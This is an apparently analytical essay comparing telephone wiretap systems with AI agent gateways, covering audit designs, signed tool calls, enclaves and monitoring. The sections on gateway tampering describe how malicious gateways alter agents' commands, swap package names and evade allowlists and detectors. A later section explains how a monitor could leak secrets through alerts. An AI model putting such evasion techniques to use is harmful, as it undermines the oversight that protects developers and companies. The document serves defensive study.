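The FCC's *Maintaining secure and accurate records* (2017) requires American carriers to record each interception "made with or without appropriate authorization". The record is a single certification that includes the phone numbers or circuits involved, the time the interception began and the identity of the officer who presented the authorisation. The carrier is responsible for its accuracy. The carrier must also tell the affected law-enforcement agencies within a reasonable time if an unauthorised person has compromised a lawful tap or if it discovers illegal surveillance on its premises, according to a copy of the rules on CustomsMobile, which republishes federal regulations.

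Carriers must also file a security plan with the FCC before they begin service. The FCC does not disclose these plans to the public. A carrier may hire a specialist company to run its taps, but it remains responsible for complying with CALEA.

These records are a poor basis for reconciliation because the certification puts the tap and its authorisation on one form, so the records of both come from the same source. An employee who taps a phone illegally probably won't fill in the required form. The rule would be stronger if it made carriers regularly compare the certifications with what their switches were doing. In *Accountable Wiretapping* (2012), Bates, Butler and colleagues found no audit process in the main American technical standard for wiretaps, and American and European law did not appear to provide for one either.

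European carriers mostly follow standards from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), which national laws make binding to different degrees. These standards divide the connection between carrier and agency into three channels: one for orders and administration, one for information about each communication, and one for its content. Keeping orders in their own channel makes it easier to maintain a separate W. A later ETSI specification, TS 103 221-1, also supplies T by letting the carrier's administration system query each piece of network equipment for the taps it is running. But the equipment itself generates the response, and in Athens the intruders had altered what the exchange reported to its operators.

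### The security order after Salt Typhoon

In January 2025, after the Salt Typhoon break-ins, the FCC tried to turn CALEA into a general security duty. It ruled that carriers must prevent all unauthorised interception on their networks, whoever is responsible. It added that they would be unlikely to manage this without basic precautions such as limiting staff to the access their role requires, changing default passwords, requiring a second form of identification at login and fixing known flaws. The duty covered a carrier's whole network, because an intruder can enter through an ordinary office system and work towards the wiretap equipment. The FCC also proposed rules that would have made a wide range of communications companies write and follow security plans.

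The ruling lasted ten months. Three industry groups asked the FCC to withdraw it, and in November 2025 the commission, under new leadership, did so by a vote of two to one. It also dropped the proposed rules. The FCC's *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems From Cybersecurity Threats* (2025) gives two reasons. The legal reason is that CALEA's security section concerns interception inside a carrier's switching premises, and the January ruling had stretched it to cover every part of the network. The practical reason is that cooperation with carriers had worked better than a uniform rule would. After discussions with the FCC, carriers had agreed to fix vulnerable equipment faster, review who has access, hunt for intruders and share more information. USTelecom's *Joint Statement on FCC Rescinding Declaratory Ruling on CALEA* (2025), from the same three groups, argues that companies need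 agility to respond to complex threats.

The legal argument is the stronger of the two, since the section does refer to switching premises. The practical argument is hard to reconcile with the rest of the order. The FCC says the ruling did not respond to the nature of the threat, but it also says that Salt Typhoon exploited publicly known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses, and the ruling demanded, among other things, that carriers fix known flaws. The carriers have now promised to do much of what the ruling demanded, but voluntarily, with no penalty under the ruling if they fail. In *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez*, Gomez (2025), who voted against the order, complains that few incentives exist to make companies deal with such weaknesses. The privacy group EPIC (2025) had argued that Congress did not pass CALEA to give carriers an excuse for negligent security.

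The FCC's narrower reading also leaves a gap, since CALEA's security section may then not cover the theft of a list of wiretap targets. The FCC holds that "interception" means acquiring a communication as it travels, not accessing stored data. The clearest evidence about Salt Typhoon's use of the wiretap systems is that the hackers copied information connected with court orders, which was presumably in storage.

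The matter may not be fully closed. In *Federal Communications Commission—Applicability of the Congressional Review Act to Order on Reconsideration* (July 2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, found that the withdrawal was itself a rule. The FCC should therefore have submitted it to Congress, which can vote to disapprove a new rule, before it took effect. The FCC had not done so because it considered the withdrawal a decision in an individual case. GAO's finding does not reinstate the January ruling, which was still withdrawn when GAO issued its decision. None of this binds AI gateways, because CALEA exempts information services.

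### An auditable wiretap, step by step

Bates and colleagues designed the missing audit process as an addition to existing wiretap systems. They wanted a court to be able to check that taps matched its orders without creating yet another readable list of who was under surveillance. Their design adds two components. The Encryptor is a device at the carrier, and the Log is a storage service somewhere else, which nobody has to trust. It works as follows:

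1. When a court approves a tap, it gives the Encryptor a secret key for that tap and the dates on which the order begins and ends.
2. The carrier's delivery equipment, which already collects data from the switches and sends it to the police, sends the Encryptor a copy of every event, such as the start of a call.
3. The Encryptor gives the event a serial number, encrypts both with that tap's key, adds the time, signs the result and sends it to the Log.
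4. The Log stores the record. It cannot read it, and cannot tell which records belong to the same tap.
5. To audit a tap, the court asks for all records from a certain period and tries its key on each one. Those that open belong to its tap. A gap in the serial numbers means that a record is missing, and a date outside the order means that the tap ran too long.

A dishonest Log could still drop records from the beginning or end of the period, where no gap would show. So the Encryptor also sends dummy records, called heartbeats, at random times. If it sends an average of λ per minute, the chance of at least one in t minutes is 1 − e^(−λt). At an average of one every ten minutes, only about 5% of half-hours would have no heartbeat if the Log dropped nothing, so a half-hour without one is grounds for suspicion.

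The design also lets an accountant count all the taps without learning about any of them. Each record carries an encrypted counter, which is 1 if the record marks the start of a new tap and 0 otherwise. Bates and colleagues use a form of encryption that allows addition, so the Log can add the encrypted counters into an encrypted total that only the accountant can decrypt. If the total for March is 13 and the courts approved 12 taps, at least one was unauthorised. The accountant can then ask for the total for the first half of the month, then for half of whichever half contains the extra tap, and so on. Ten requests are enough to find the hour in which it began.

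A count can miss a substitution, because an employee who tapped the wrong phone in place of an approved one would leave the total unchanged. The court that approved the tap would discover the substitution if it audited that tap, because none of the records would open with the court's key.

Cost isn't much of an obstacle. Bates and colleagues estimate that three ordinary PCs (slightly more, by their own figures) could have handled all 20,899 American orders in 2008 for pen registers, which record whom a person calls but not what they say. Each PC could process about 30 events a second, and an AI agent gateway that handles a million calls a day averages fewer than 12 a second. However, the prototype recorded only calls that matched a list of approved orders, so the tests measured its speed but not whether it would catch an illegal tap. The design also did not yet cover taps on the content of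 calls, which were only about 2% of orders but are the most intrusive.

A more serious limit is that the Encryptor records only what the delivery equipment sends it. Bates and colleagues assume an honest carrier and say their design would not have prevented the Athens taps, in which someone had changed the switch's software. It would probably not have recorded them either, because the copied calls went straight to the shadow phones. When an unknown reseller runs the gateway, the operator's honesty is in doubt. One possible remedy is attestation, in which hardware provides evidence of which program the gateway is running. Without something like it, the design suits a company that trusts its gateway's software but worries about its administrators.

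### Letting the public check secret orders

Frankle and colleagues wanted people outside the courts to be able to check too. They studied demands for stored data, which American courts often seal, hiding them from the public. In 2016 Google received 27,850 requests from American law-enforcement agencies, affecting 57,392 accounts. Those figures are public only because Google chose to publish them. Judge Stephen Smith, who has handled such requests, has pointed out that courts forget many sealed orders, so temporary seals become permanent. Targets can't appeal against orders they don't know about, and the company that receives an order usually has little reason to appeal.

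The proposed remedy is a public append-only ledger. When a judge signs an order, the judge posts the date on which the seal ends and a commitment to the order, which is a string of characters that matches only that order and reveals nothing about it. When the seal ends, anyone can demand the order and check it against the commitment, so the court can neither forget the order nor replace it with another. When the agency requests data, it posts a commitment to the request and a zero-knowledge argument, a kind of mathematical proof, which shows that the request matches an order some judge has signed and reveals nothing else. The company does the same for the data it hands over. A prosecutor with a forged order could not produce a valid argument, because no judge would have posted a matching commitment.

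The courts could also publish the total number of orders without any judge disclosing their own count. Each judge would split their count into random-looking shares that add up to it, then send one share to each of twelve appeals courts. With three courts, for example, a judge who had signed 7 orders might send 412, −880 and 475. Each court would add up the shares it received, and the sum of the courts' totals would be the national figure. A judge's count would stay secret unless all the courts pooled their shares.

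An agency and a company that conspire can defeat this system by posting nothing to the ledger. Frankle and colleagues propose that a judge check the ledger when the data is used as evidence in a trial. This check is reasonable for police work, but much intelligence gathering never leads to a trial.

They contrast their design with one by Kroll, Felten and Boneh, which uses cryptography to prevent misuse rather than expose it. In that design, investigators can open the data only with legal authorisation. This would be better where possible, but it is difficult at a gateway, which needs the plain text for much of its work. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*, by Goldwasser and Park, addresses a harder case, in which both the law and the order are secret. Their cryptography could show the public that officials had followed the same rules consistently, but not whether the rules were good.

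### Who audits the auditor

Each of these designs requires trusting someone. Bates and colleagues trust the court and the accountant, because a corrupt court could approve illegal taps and a corrupt accountant could report false totals anyway. They do not trust the Log. This seems right, because a storage company has no authority of its own and is easier to replace than a court. Frankle and colleagues trust the judges to post their orders but assume that agencies and companies may cheat.

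No court supervises a company that runs a gateway. The company can pay an outside auditor, but the auditor then depends on it for the fee and perhaps also for access, as the investigators of the Hugging Face break-in depended on OpenAI. Adding a second auditor to check the first raises the same problem. It is probably more useful to give copies of the log's latest hash to people who would benefit from exposing each other's misconduct, such as the company's security department, a works council and a large customer. Hiding a change to the log would then require all of them to agree. They don't need to see any transcripts, so the arrangement doesn't give thieves new places to look for passwords.

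Secrecy orders limit what an audit can achieve, whoever the auditor is. Suppose a vendor hosts the bank's gateway, and investigators serve the vendor with a warrant for one developer's transcripts and a gag order. The vendor has to read the files, and the log is supposed to contain every read. If the vendor records this one, the bank will find an entry without an approval and ask about it. If the vendor leaves it out, the log is incomplete, and the bank can't tell this omission from one that hides a theft. A British company that has received a technical capability notice is in a similar position, because it may not disclose the notice.

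A commitment could, in principle, solve this. The vendor would log a sealed entry that revealed only the date on which the seal would end, and the bank could check the order then. But Frankle and colleagues note that even the existence of an order can reveal too much. In a district with little crime, for instance, a criminal group might notice that a judge had approved some surveillance. Similarly, if a gateway served forty developers, all forty would learn from one sealed entry that investigators were interested in someone there, and the one with something to hide might guess that they were the target.

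## Detecting and preventing tampering by a gateway

A log can help a company supervise its own administrators, but a programmer who buys access from an unknown reseller has no reason to trust the reseller's log. That programmer needs controls that work even if the reseller is dishonest. The simplest is to inspect each tool call before running it. Stronger controls require support from the model provider or special hardware.

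### Checking tool calls before they run

Liu and colleagues measured 428 gateways and also tested two checks that customers can set up themselves. The first was a strict allowlist, which blocked any command that fetched something from an unlisted web domain or installed an unlisted package. They tried it on 1,000 harmless commands and 1,000 altered ones. In half of the altered commands, the gateway had replaced a package's name with that of a similarly named malicious package. According to Crosley, the allowlist blocked every altered command and 1.0% of the harmless ones. The harmless commands it blocked were all downloads from mirror sites missing from the list.

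Liu and colleagues then tested the allowlist against an attacker who knew about it and could, for example, put the harmful file on an approved domain. The allowlist stopped none of these attacks. It also checks only for the two kinds of harm in the samples. Many harmful actions in the experiment by Fu and colleagues involved no domain or package, and an allowlist denied fewer than half of the harmful actions.

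The second check, anomaly screening, scores each command on visible features, such as risky shell patterns and how random its arguments look. It flagged 89.0% of the plain injections, 50.0% of the swapped packages and 50.9% of the injections hidden behind a trigger, but also 6.7% of the harmless commands. When Liu and colleagues allowed only 1% false positives, it caught 43.5% of the plain injections and almost none of the swapped packages.

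A false-positive rate of 6.7% is high for a check that runs all day. Suppose an agent runs 1,000 harmless commands and one plain injection. Screening would raise about 67 false alarms and have an 89% chance of flagging the injection. Only about one alarm in 76 would be real, and a developer would probably have stopped reading the alarms before it appeared.

All these figures come from synthetic commands that Liu and colleagues generated with their own scripts. The figures are useful for comparing the two checks, but they don't predict how either would perform against a real operator who adapts to it.

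Neither check is designed to judge the code an agent writes. Luo and colleagues tested several detectors on altered code edits, allowing 5% false positives. The best one, which looks for statistically unusual text, caught 30% of the alterations in a set of programming exercises and 9% in a set of real bug fixes. The altered code was valid, looked ordinary, and often passed the project's public tests.

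A check can also fail without anyone noticing. In Claude Code, a developer can install a hook, a script that runs before each tool call and can block it. Crosley warns that if the script crashes or times out, Claude Code treats the tool call as if the hook had not objected. A mistyped file path disables the hook.

A developer can use these checks to confirm that a command is of a permitted kind, but not that the model wrote it, because the developer never receives the original to compare it with.

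### How a provider could sign a tool call

Liu and colleagues propose that providers sign their responses, much as email systems sign messages under a standard called DKIM. The provider would keep a private key, which creates signatures, and publish a matching public key, which can only check them. Combining their proposal with a design by Luo and colleagues, the process would be:

1. The agent's software gets the provider's public key by a route that the gateway does not control, such as a direct connection to the provider's website.
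2. It sends its request, q, with a nonce, n, which is a random number it uses only once.
3. The model, whose name is m, answers with the tool call c. The provider signs b = (m, n, H(q), H(c)), where H is a hash function, and attaches the signature to the response.
4. The gateway passes on the response and the signature.
5. The agent's software works out b for itself, using the model it asked for, the nonce and request it sent, and the tool call it received. It runs the tool call only if the signature is valid for that b.

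If the provider signs `npm test` and the gateway delivers `echo hello`, the hash of the delivered command won't match the signed one. The gateway can't sign a new hash without the provider's private key, so the agent refuses to run the command. If the gateway instead sends the request to a cheaper model from the same provider, the signed model name won't match the one the agent requested.

The nonce prevents the gateway from reusing old responses. Without it, an operator could save a genuine signed command to delete a folder and deliver it again a week later. *The AIDP Provenance Seal and Serving Register* (Flores, 2026) proposes a signature without a nonce and recommends that clients reject any signature more than an hour old. An operator could still replay a response undetected within that hour.

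### Making signatures work in practice

Luo and colleagues built a working version called sign-c, with a small program beside the agent and another in front of the model. Honest gateways often change the order of fields or the spacing in a response, which would invalidate a signature over the exact bytes, so sign-c hashes only the response's tool calls, in order, and the reason the model stopped.

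A dishonest gateway operator could also delete the signature, which would work if the agent accepted unsigned responses. Because the provider signs everything, the program beside the agent is set up in advance to treat a missing signature as a failure. The operator can still withhold the response, but the user would notice that.

In tests, sign-c rejected every altered response and accepted all 694 unaltered ones in one benchmark. It added about 3 milliseconds to responses that typically took the model about 18 seconds. The rejection rate is unsurprising, since getting an alteration past sign-c would require breaking the cryptography. It is harder to establish that sign-c accepts honest traffic, and the tests covered only reordered fields and changed spacing. They did not cover gateways that translate between providers' formats, which is one of the main reasons people use a gateway.

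Agents usually stream a response in pieces and may act on an early piece before a signature at the end arrives. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) links the pieces in a chain of hashes, like the entries of an append-only log, and lets the provider sign checkpoints along the way.

The designs also differ in what they sign. sign-c covers tool calls but not the accompanying text, so a gateway could still change the explanation that persuades a developer to approve a command. Flores's draft covers the text of the answer but apparently not the tool calls, which makes it a poor fit for coding agents.

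A valid signature proves that the provider vouched for this tool call in response to this request. Anyone with the public key can check it, so a customer could use it as evidence in a later dispute. It does not prove that the named model generated the call, because a provider can sign a false name, as Flores points out. The customer would then have lasting evidence of the lie. The hidden limits that Anthropic briefly placed on Claude Fable 5 would not have invalidated a signature either.

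### Who signs responses today

No major provider appears to sign its tool calls. Liu and colleagues found none that did in April 2026, and they found no mechanism for signing tool calls in the Model Context Protocol either. In August, Flores knew of no provider that signed its responses. According to *Tool-Use Binding* (2026), another proposal from August, tool calls from Anthropic and OpenAI contain a name and arguments in a fixed format that software can check, but nothing ties the arguments to what the model produced.

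Several people have proposed ways to fill the gap. Flores's proposal is an Internet-Draft, a document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force and that expires after six months. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026), also an Internet-Draft, proposes receipts signed inside protected hardware. An open-source tool, *llm_sign*, would let a provider sign with the key that already identifies its web server, so customers would not need to get a new one.

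Some smaller services already issue signed receipts. Phala's *Verify a Response* describes receipts from a gateway that runs in protected hardware, and the reseller NanoGPT offers them for requests that it runs in such hardware. Phala's gateway signs its own receipts, so they are not the provider signatures that Liu and colleagues want. Ordinary software also does not check them, and Phala warns that pointing an agent at its address verifies nothing unless the customer also installs a program that does.

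Signing took about 2 milliseconds per response in the sign-c tests, so the delay can hardly be what is stopping the large providers from doing it. *Toward Trustworthy LLM Router Ecosystems* argues that defences must suit the incentives of users, gateways and providers. Providers may see little benefit in protecting customers of resellers they never authorised. Large companies that run their own gateways might have more success asking for signatures.

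### Secrets in the request and honest edits

Signing the response does not protect a database password in the request, because the gateway reads the request before the provider receives it. An optional layer in sign-c would hide the password by encrypting the request all the way to the provider's side, leaving only routing details, such as the model's name, readable. But if a bank's staff used this layer, the bank's own gateway could no longer block requests that contain customers' account numbers.

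Signatures also interfere with legitimate edits. Suppose the bank's gateway removes a password from a prompt before forwarding it. The provider signs the hash of the edited request, which doesn't match the hash of what the agent sent, so the agent rejects a valid answer.

Guan's solution is for the gateway to sign a receipt for each edit. The receipt records the request's hash before and after the edit, so the agent can trace the changes from what it sent to what the model received. Edits to responses work the same way. A receipt shows who made an edit but not whether the edit was reasonable, and the agent may never see the edited version. This suits the bank, whose staff already have to trust its gateway, but it is of little use with an unknown reseller, because customers have no reason to accept the reseller's receipts.

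*VeriRouter* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to limit the edits a gateway can make. The gateway's operator commits in advance to a set of rules for choosing models and a private collection of text that the gateway may add to requests. An independent auditor reviews both. For each response, the gateway supplies zero-knowledge proofs, which show, without revealing the rules, that it followed them. The customer also needs the provider's signature to know that the response came back unaltered.

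Proving the choice of model takes about 22 seconds, and proving the edit takes about 4. The customer waits only about 4 extra seconds per turn, presumably because much of this work happens while the model is answering. If the gateway chooses a model once for the whole conversation, the extra wait falls to about a tenth of a second. The system allows additions but requires the customer's own messages to arrive intact, so the bank still couldn't use it to remove a password.

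### Attested gateways

*The Proxy Knows Too Much*, by Xie and colleagues, describes a gateway called AEGIS that needs no cooperation from the provider. The part that handles plain text runs in an enclave, an isolated area of a computer that the rest of the machine, including its operating system, cannot read or change. The hardware can issue an attestation, a signed statement containing a hash of the program in the enclave. AEGIS uses it as follows:

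1. The operator publishes the program's source code and records the release in a public append-only log. The customer reviews the code, builds the program from it and keeps the resulting hash.
2. A small program on the customer's laptop sends the gateway a nonce. The enclave returns an attestation that includes the program's hash, the nonce and a fingerprint of the enclave's certificate.
3. If all three match, the laptop sends the request over an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave. Otherwise it sends nothing.
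4. The operator's ordinary server checks the customer's account and chooses which provider account to use. It never receives the request itself, and it can only choose among destinations built into the enclave's program.
5. The enclave forwards the request and the response unchanged, and reports the number of tokens to the operator for billing.

With AEGIS, customers verify the hardware before sending a prompt, so the operator learns nothing from the prompt if the check fails. Some earlier gateways in enclaves let customers verify the hardware only after they had sent their prompts.

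The enclave's program does very little, so it is only 851 lines long. A broader count puts it at 1,236 lines, compared with 10,434 for the nearest open-source equivalent. Using it adds about 6 milliseconds to a small request, about 2 of them from the enclave itself, and 183 milliseconds to a 4 MB request. To test whether customers could realistically review the code, Xie and colleagues planted ten faults in it, one at a time, and asked two coding agents to find them. Codex found eight and Claude Code found all ten. These results are encouraging, but a malicious author would try harder to hide a fault than researchers planting one for a test.

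The design assumes that the operator controls everything on the machine outside the enclave, that the provider is honest and that the hardware works. It excludes physical attacks and attacks that infer secrets from the processor's behaviour, both of which researchers have used to break enclaves. The prototype runs on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, so Amazon supplies the hardware, vouches for the attestations and owns the machine. A customer of an anonymous reseller would probably be glad to trust Amazon instead, but this is less useful to someone who worries that a government could compel Amazon to cooperate.

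An operator can still learn something from the size and timing of the encrypted pieces. In a streamed response, these can reveal the length of each token, and earlier research has reconstructed text from such patterns. The operator is unusually well placed to do this because it can send its own prompts and see which patterns they produce. Padding the pieces to a uniform size would help, but AEGIS does not do this yet.

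The provider's credentials also remain on the operator's ordinary server. Malware like that in the poisoned LiteLLM releases could still steal them, but could not read the conversations in the enclave.

Before any prompt leaves the laptop, AEGIS proves to the customer that a known program will forward it unchanged. It does not hide the prompt from the model provider. It also does not suit an employer that wants to filter or record what its staff send, because the enclave does neither.

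### Meta's sealed chats

A provider can use the same hardware to prevent itself from reading users' messages. On May 13, 2026, Meta announced Incognito Chat, a mode for its AI assistant in WhatsApp and the Meta AI app, which Christakis and Swire (2026) describe in *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats*. The user's phone checks an attestation from Meta's server, then encrypts the message with a key it shares only with the enclave and sends it through a relay run by another company, Fastly. Fastly can identify the user but cannot read the message, while Meta receives the encrypted message without the user's identity. The model runs inside the enclave, which encrypts the answer and then deletes everything from memory.

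Two outside security firms have examined the underlying system, which Meta already used to summarise messages. Trail of Bits found 28 problems, eight of them serious. One would have let malicious software running beneath the enclave read its memory. Meta fixed all eight before launch. NCC Group noted that Meta and the relay could identify users if they colluded. Users also have to trust the chipmakers, AMD and Nvidia. Christakis and Swire therefore call the design the closest available equivalent to end-to-end encryption, but not the same thing.

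Users give up some convenience because the assistant remembers nothing from one session to the next. Meta also cannot learn from the conversations to improve its models, but a court cannot order it to hand over chats it never had.

### Hiding content from the people who monitor it

Christakis and Swire sum up the drawback as "cannot read, cannot moderate". Meta's safety software still runs, but inside the enclave. The model refuses some requests itself, and separate classifiers can block others. Meta sets the rules but can't see when they are applied, so unless a user reports a conversation, nobody at the company can review a refusal, notice a new kind of abuse in the chats or warn the police about a threat.

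That loss would matter more for agents. If Anthropic had sealed its traffic as Meta does, classifiers in the enclave might have refused some of the requests in the hacking campaign of September 2025, but no one at the company could have pieced the campaign together or warned the victims. Sealing the model also hides only part of what an agent does. Phala cautions that its protection doesn't cover tools or MCP servers, so a tool's owner still receives the tool calls.

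Sealing may also suit providers for the wrong reason, because it could weaken lawsuits against them. People who sue AI companies over deaths linked to chatbots often argue that the company knew, or should have known, about the danger. Christakis and Swire observe that careful monitoring gives these plaintiffs more evidence, while a provider that can't read chats knows less that could be used against it. They suggest holding providers responsible for how they design the safety rules, since outsiders can't judge how a company handled a particular sealed chat.

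### Would narrow alerts be enough?

A possible compromise is to put a monitor inside the enclave and let it send out only a brief alert. Meta's classifiers already read everything, but they don't report what they find. A company's monitor could be limited to sending one of three results for each request: nothing wrong, possible leaked password, or possible attack. Attestation would let employees confirm that this was the program running.

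Three possible results carry at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits per request. Xie and colleagues use the same calculation to bound an operator's influence on AEGIS, where the choice is among three destinations. A random 12-character password contains about 79 bits, so a malicious monitor could leak one over 50 requests by encoding it in false alerts. Employees would have to rely on a review of the monitor's code, and a monitor that understands language is much harder to review than 851 lines that forward messages.

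The size of an alert in bits also doesn't show what the alert is about. A single bit is enough to report that a person mentioned a union. An honest monitor with that rule would be an effective surveillance tool, so employees need to know the rules as well as the size of the alert. But if the rules are public, attackers can practice evading them. The allowlist tested by Liu and colleagues failed completely once the attacker knew of it. An auditor could approve secret rules, as in *VeriRouter*, but employees would then have to trust the auditor.

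Narrow alerts would also miss some serious misuse. Christakis and Swire note that classifiers can fail to catch someone who builds up to a harmful request over many messages. To recognise a campaign spread over several weeks, the monitor would have to keep information from earlier conversations, which Meta's enclave is designed to discard. If the monitor did keep this information, whoever controls the machine may be able to erase the most recent of it by restoring an older copy.

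Someone has to act on each alert. If a monitor wrongly flagged one chat in a thousand, a service with a million chats a day would produce 1,000 false alerts daily. The operator could suspend every flagged user without knowing what they had written, which would be unfair to most of them. Or it could have the enclave release the flagged chats, which would turn the monitor into an interception system. Attestation would still improve on earlier wiretap systems. The intruders in Athens changed a switch's software while the switch kept reporting that nothing had changed. In an attested system with a public log, changing the rules would change the hash, and customers' software would not connect until someone had approved the new hash. It would also be harder for a government to have the rules changed in secret.

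Narrow alerts seem most promising for problems that a company can define in advance, such as a password leaving its network. They would have been much less useful after the Hugging Face break-in, when investigators needed about 1,300 transcripts to work out what the agents had been trying to do. An enclave could keep encrypted transcripts for such emergencies, but its users would have to trust whoever held the keys.

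## How far the wiretap record applies to AI gateways

Security researchers have argued for decades against giving anyone the keys to other people's messages, and they cite the wiretap cases as evidence. Applied to AI gateways, their argument has four premises:

1. A built-in intercept function makes interception cheaper for whoever gains control of it.
2. People have captured such functions despite legal limits on their use.
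3. AI gateways share the features that made this possible.
4. The expected harm from capture exceeds the harm that monitoring prevents, or a company could get the same benefit with less exposure.

Therefore companies and governments should not build interception chokepoints into AI systems, or should do so only under strict conditions.

Premises 1 and 2 support a conclusion about telephone networks, which is that a wiretap function adds a real danger. Premise 3 extends that conclusion to AI. Only premise 4 bears on whether to build anything. In symbols, the extra harm that a chokepoint brings in a year is

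E = p₁H₁ − p₀H₀

where p₁ is the chance of a harmful intrusion with the chokepoint and H₁ is the average damage, while p₀ and H₀ are the same quantities without it. If B is the harm that monitoring prevents and E is larger than B, nobody should build the chokepoint. If some other design has about the same B and a smaller E, people should build that instead. Someone who accepts the first three premises and rejects the fourth should build the gateway and guard it well.

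### Would intruders have managed without the function?

An intruder deep inside a phone network may not need a wiretap function to intercept calls. Nextgov's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024) reports that, according to a senior FBI official, the Salt Typhoon hackers got into the wiretap systems but did not necessarily enter the networks through them. Forensic analysis of two victims had found the hackers in other parts of the network. In Athens, the intruders could rewrite the software on a running switch that handled every call unencrypted, so they could perhaps have written their own code to copy calls.

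The published evidence doesn't establish that the wiretap function caused the breaches, although some politicians say it did. At a hearing recorded in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Signal Under Siege* (2025), Senator Maria Cantwell said the wiretap systems "became an open door for Chinese intelligence".

The wiretap record does support a weaker version of premise 1. The Athens intruders did not have to write the copying software or test it on a live exchange, where a mistake could have cut off calls. Carriers keep lists of tapped numbers, like the court-order information that Salt Typhoon copied, only because they run taps.

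The premise applies differently to gateways because a gateway has to handle plain text to work. An intruder who controls one can therefore read live traffic whether or not the company monitors it, and monitoring mostly adds stored history for the intruder to read. So the built-in function is the gateway itself, and the fair comparison is with agents that connect directly to their provider. Without a gateway, an intruder who wanted to read a whole company's traffic would have to break into the provider or into one laptop after another. But each laptop might hold the provider's key, so p₀H₀ is not zero either.

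### A record without a denominator

News reports cover wiretap systems that someone has captured and leave out those that nobody has misused. Without a count of both, the known cases can't be used to calculate how often such systems are captured.

TMCnet's *Illegal Wiretapping* (2007), a post on an industry blog about lawful intercept, describes the Athens affair as reassuring. It argues that the operation required time, commitment, rare expertise and undetected access, which were beyond the average criminal or even organised crime. That may be true of criminals, but the people who most want to hear a prime minister's calls often work for states, which can supply all four.

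News reports also leave out captures that nobody has discovered. *Story of the Greek Wiretapping Scandal* (Schneier, 2007) quotes Prevelakis and Spinellis as saying that major network break-ins are very uncommon but also hard to investigate. As an illustration, suppose that 1,000 carriers have run wiretap systems for 20 years and that ten captures are known. If there were no others, that is one capture per 2,000 system-years, or about a 1% chance that a given system is captured at some point in 20 years. If investigators discover only one capture in ten, the chance is almost 10%, and nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth.

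The rate has probably risen as well. In 2025 testimony to Congress, quoted on Schneier on Security, the cryptographer Matt Blaze said that compromising the phone network is "now little different from performing any other kind of computer intrusion".

The phrase "despite legal limits" also fits some cases better than others. Greece had no decree setting out procedures for these taps until the affair was over, so the Athens case is weak evidence of how well such procedures work. The Telecom Italia case is better evidence, because prosecutors accused the person who handled the lawful requests. The known cases show that capture can happen at large, well-funded carriers and that rules alone do not prevent it, but not that it is likely in any particular system.

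Liu and colleagues caught 9 of 428 gateways injecting malicious code, and Wiz found 294 of 3,074 exposed gateways unlocked. Neither sample represents all gateways, and an unlocked gateway has not necessarily been taken over. But no comparable figures exist for wiretap systems, so the case against carelessly run or anonymous gateways hardly needs the wiretap record.

### What gateways share with wiretap systems

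Blaze's testimony is useful for premise 3 because it describes what has made wiretap systems easier to attack since the 1990s, and most of this also applies to AI gateways. According to The Washington Times (2025), Blaze mentioned switches that engineers manage remotely, wiretap data sent to the police over the internet, and companies acting as clearing houses between police and carriers. Blaze also said that a wiretap no longer has a person in the loop, although CALEA still requires a carrier's employee to intervene.

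| Feature | Wiretap systems | AI gateways |
|---|---|---|
| Readable content | Calls cross the switch unencrypted | Requests and responses are plain text inside the gateway |
| Remote management | Often over the internet | Over a network, and sometimes open to the internet |
| Intermediaries | Clearing houses between police and carriers | Resellers and hosting vendors between agents and providers |
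| Human involvement | Less than in the past | Almost none for each request |
| Who decides to have one | The legislature | Usually the agent's owner, an employer or a customer |
| Power over the traffic | Copying | Copying, blocking, altering and rerouting |

Critics of the comparison can point to the fifth row, because for many gateways the agent's owner chooses, discloses and runs the gateway. A company reading its own agents' requests is very different from someone tapping a stranger's phone, and a customer who dislikes a commercial gateway can stop using it.

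Ownership gives little protection against an intruder, though, since Vodafone owned the switches that were compromised. Disclosure helps developers object to a policy of reading transcripts, but it doesn't reveal that someone has stolen the administrator's password. Customers leave only if they suspect something, and the users whose sessions ended up on the researchers' decoy gateways had presumably chosen their reseller.

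As the last row shows, an intruder who captures a gateway can make an agent run a command on a developer's laptop, which could make the capture worse than that of a wiretap system. Altering a command is riskier for the intruder than copying traffic, because it leaves evidence in the agent's history and perhaps on the disk, while copying leaves none that a customer would see. A patient spy might therefore only read the traffic, much as the Athens intruders listened to calls. Premise 3 seems sound on the whole, and the danger is greatest where agents run commands without anyone's approval.

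### Researchers and law enforcement

Researchers who studied the wiretap cases agree that intercept functions are dangerous, but their advice ranges from not building them to building them more carefully. *The Greek Cellphone Tapping Scandal* (Bellovin, 2007) concludes from the Athens case that built-in wiretap facilities are "really dangerous, and are easily abused", and that logging and process matter, including logs kept for reasons other than security. *A Phone Exchange Rootkit* (Spinellis, 2007) reports that Blaze also saw the affair as evidence that intercept interfaces become inviting targets. Schneier objects that the technology works equally well for anyone who controls it. The Schneier on Security post about Salt Typhoon calls that case another example, but says only that the hackers "might have" reached the wiretap systems.

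All three co-wrote *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015), a 15-author paper against requiring companies to guarantee law enforcement access to all data. The paper reports that police organisations lobbied for such a requirement in the 1990s and failed, and that innovation on the internet then flourished. That is some evidence against the requirement, but it doesn't measure how many investigations failed for lack of access.

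Blaze's 2025 proposals are more moderate. Muffett's *Matt Blaze* reproduces written testimony in which Blaze calls court-authorised wiretaps an important tool but says it is dangerous to design new services around wiretapping. At a minimum, Blaze wants continual security testing and wiretap functions that are off by default. Muffett thinks this leaves too much room for risk.

The Athens case seems to support Muffett's point about the default setting. Vodafone was not using the wiretap function on its switches, but the intruders called it directly. Turning a function off in software may not stop someone who can change the software. If the switches had not contained the function, the intruders would have had to write their own.

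Others accept the wiretap function and want better rules for it. Former White House official John Ackerly calls for clearer security standards for wiretap systems in Nextgov's *It’s time to rethink how wiretaps work after Chinese hack, experts say* (2024).

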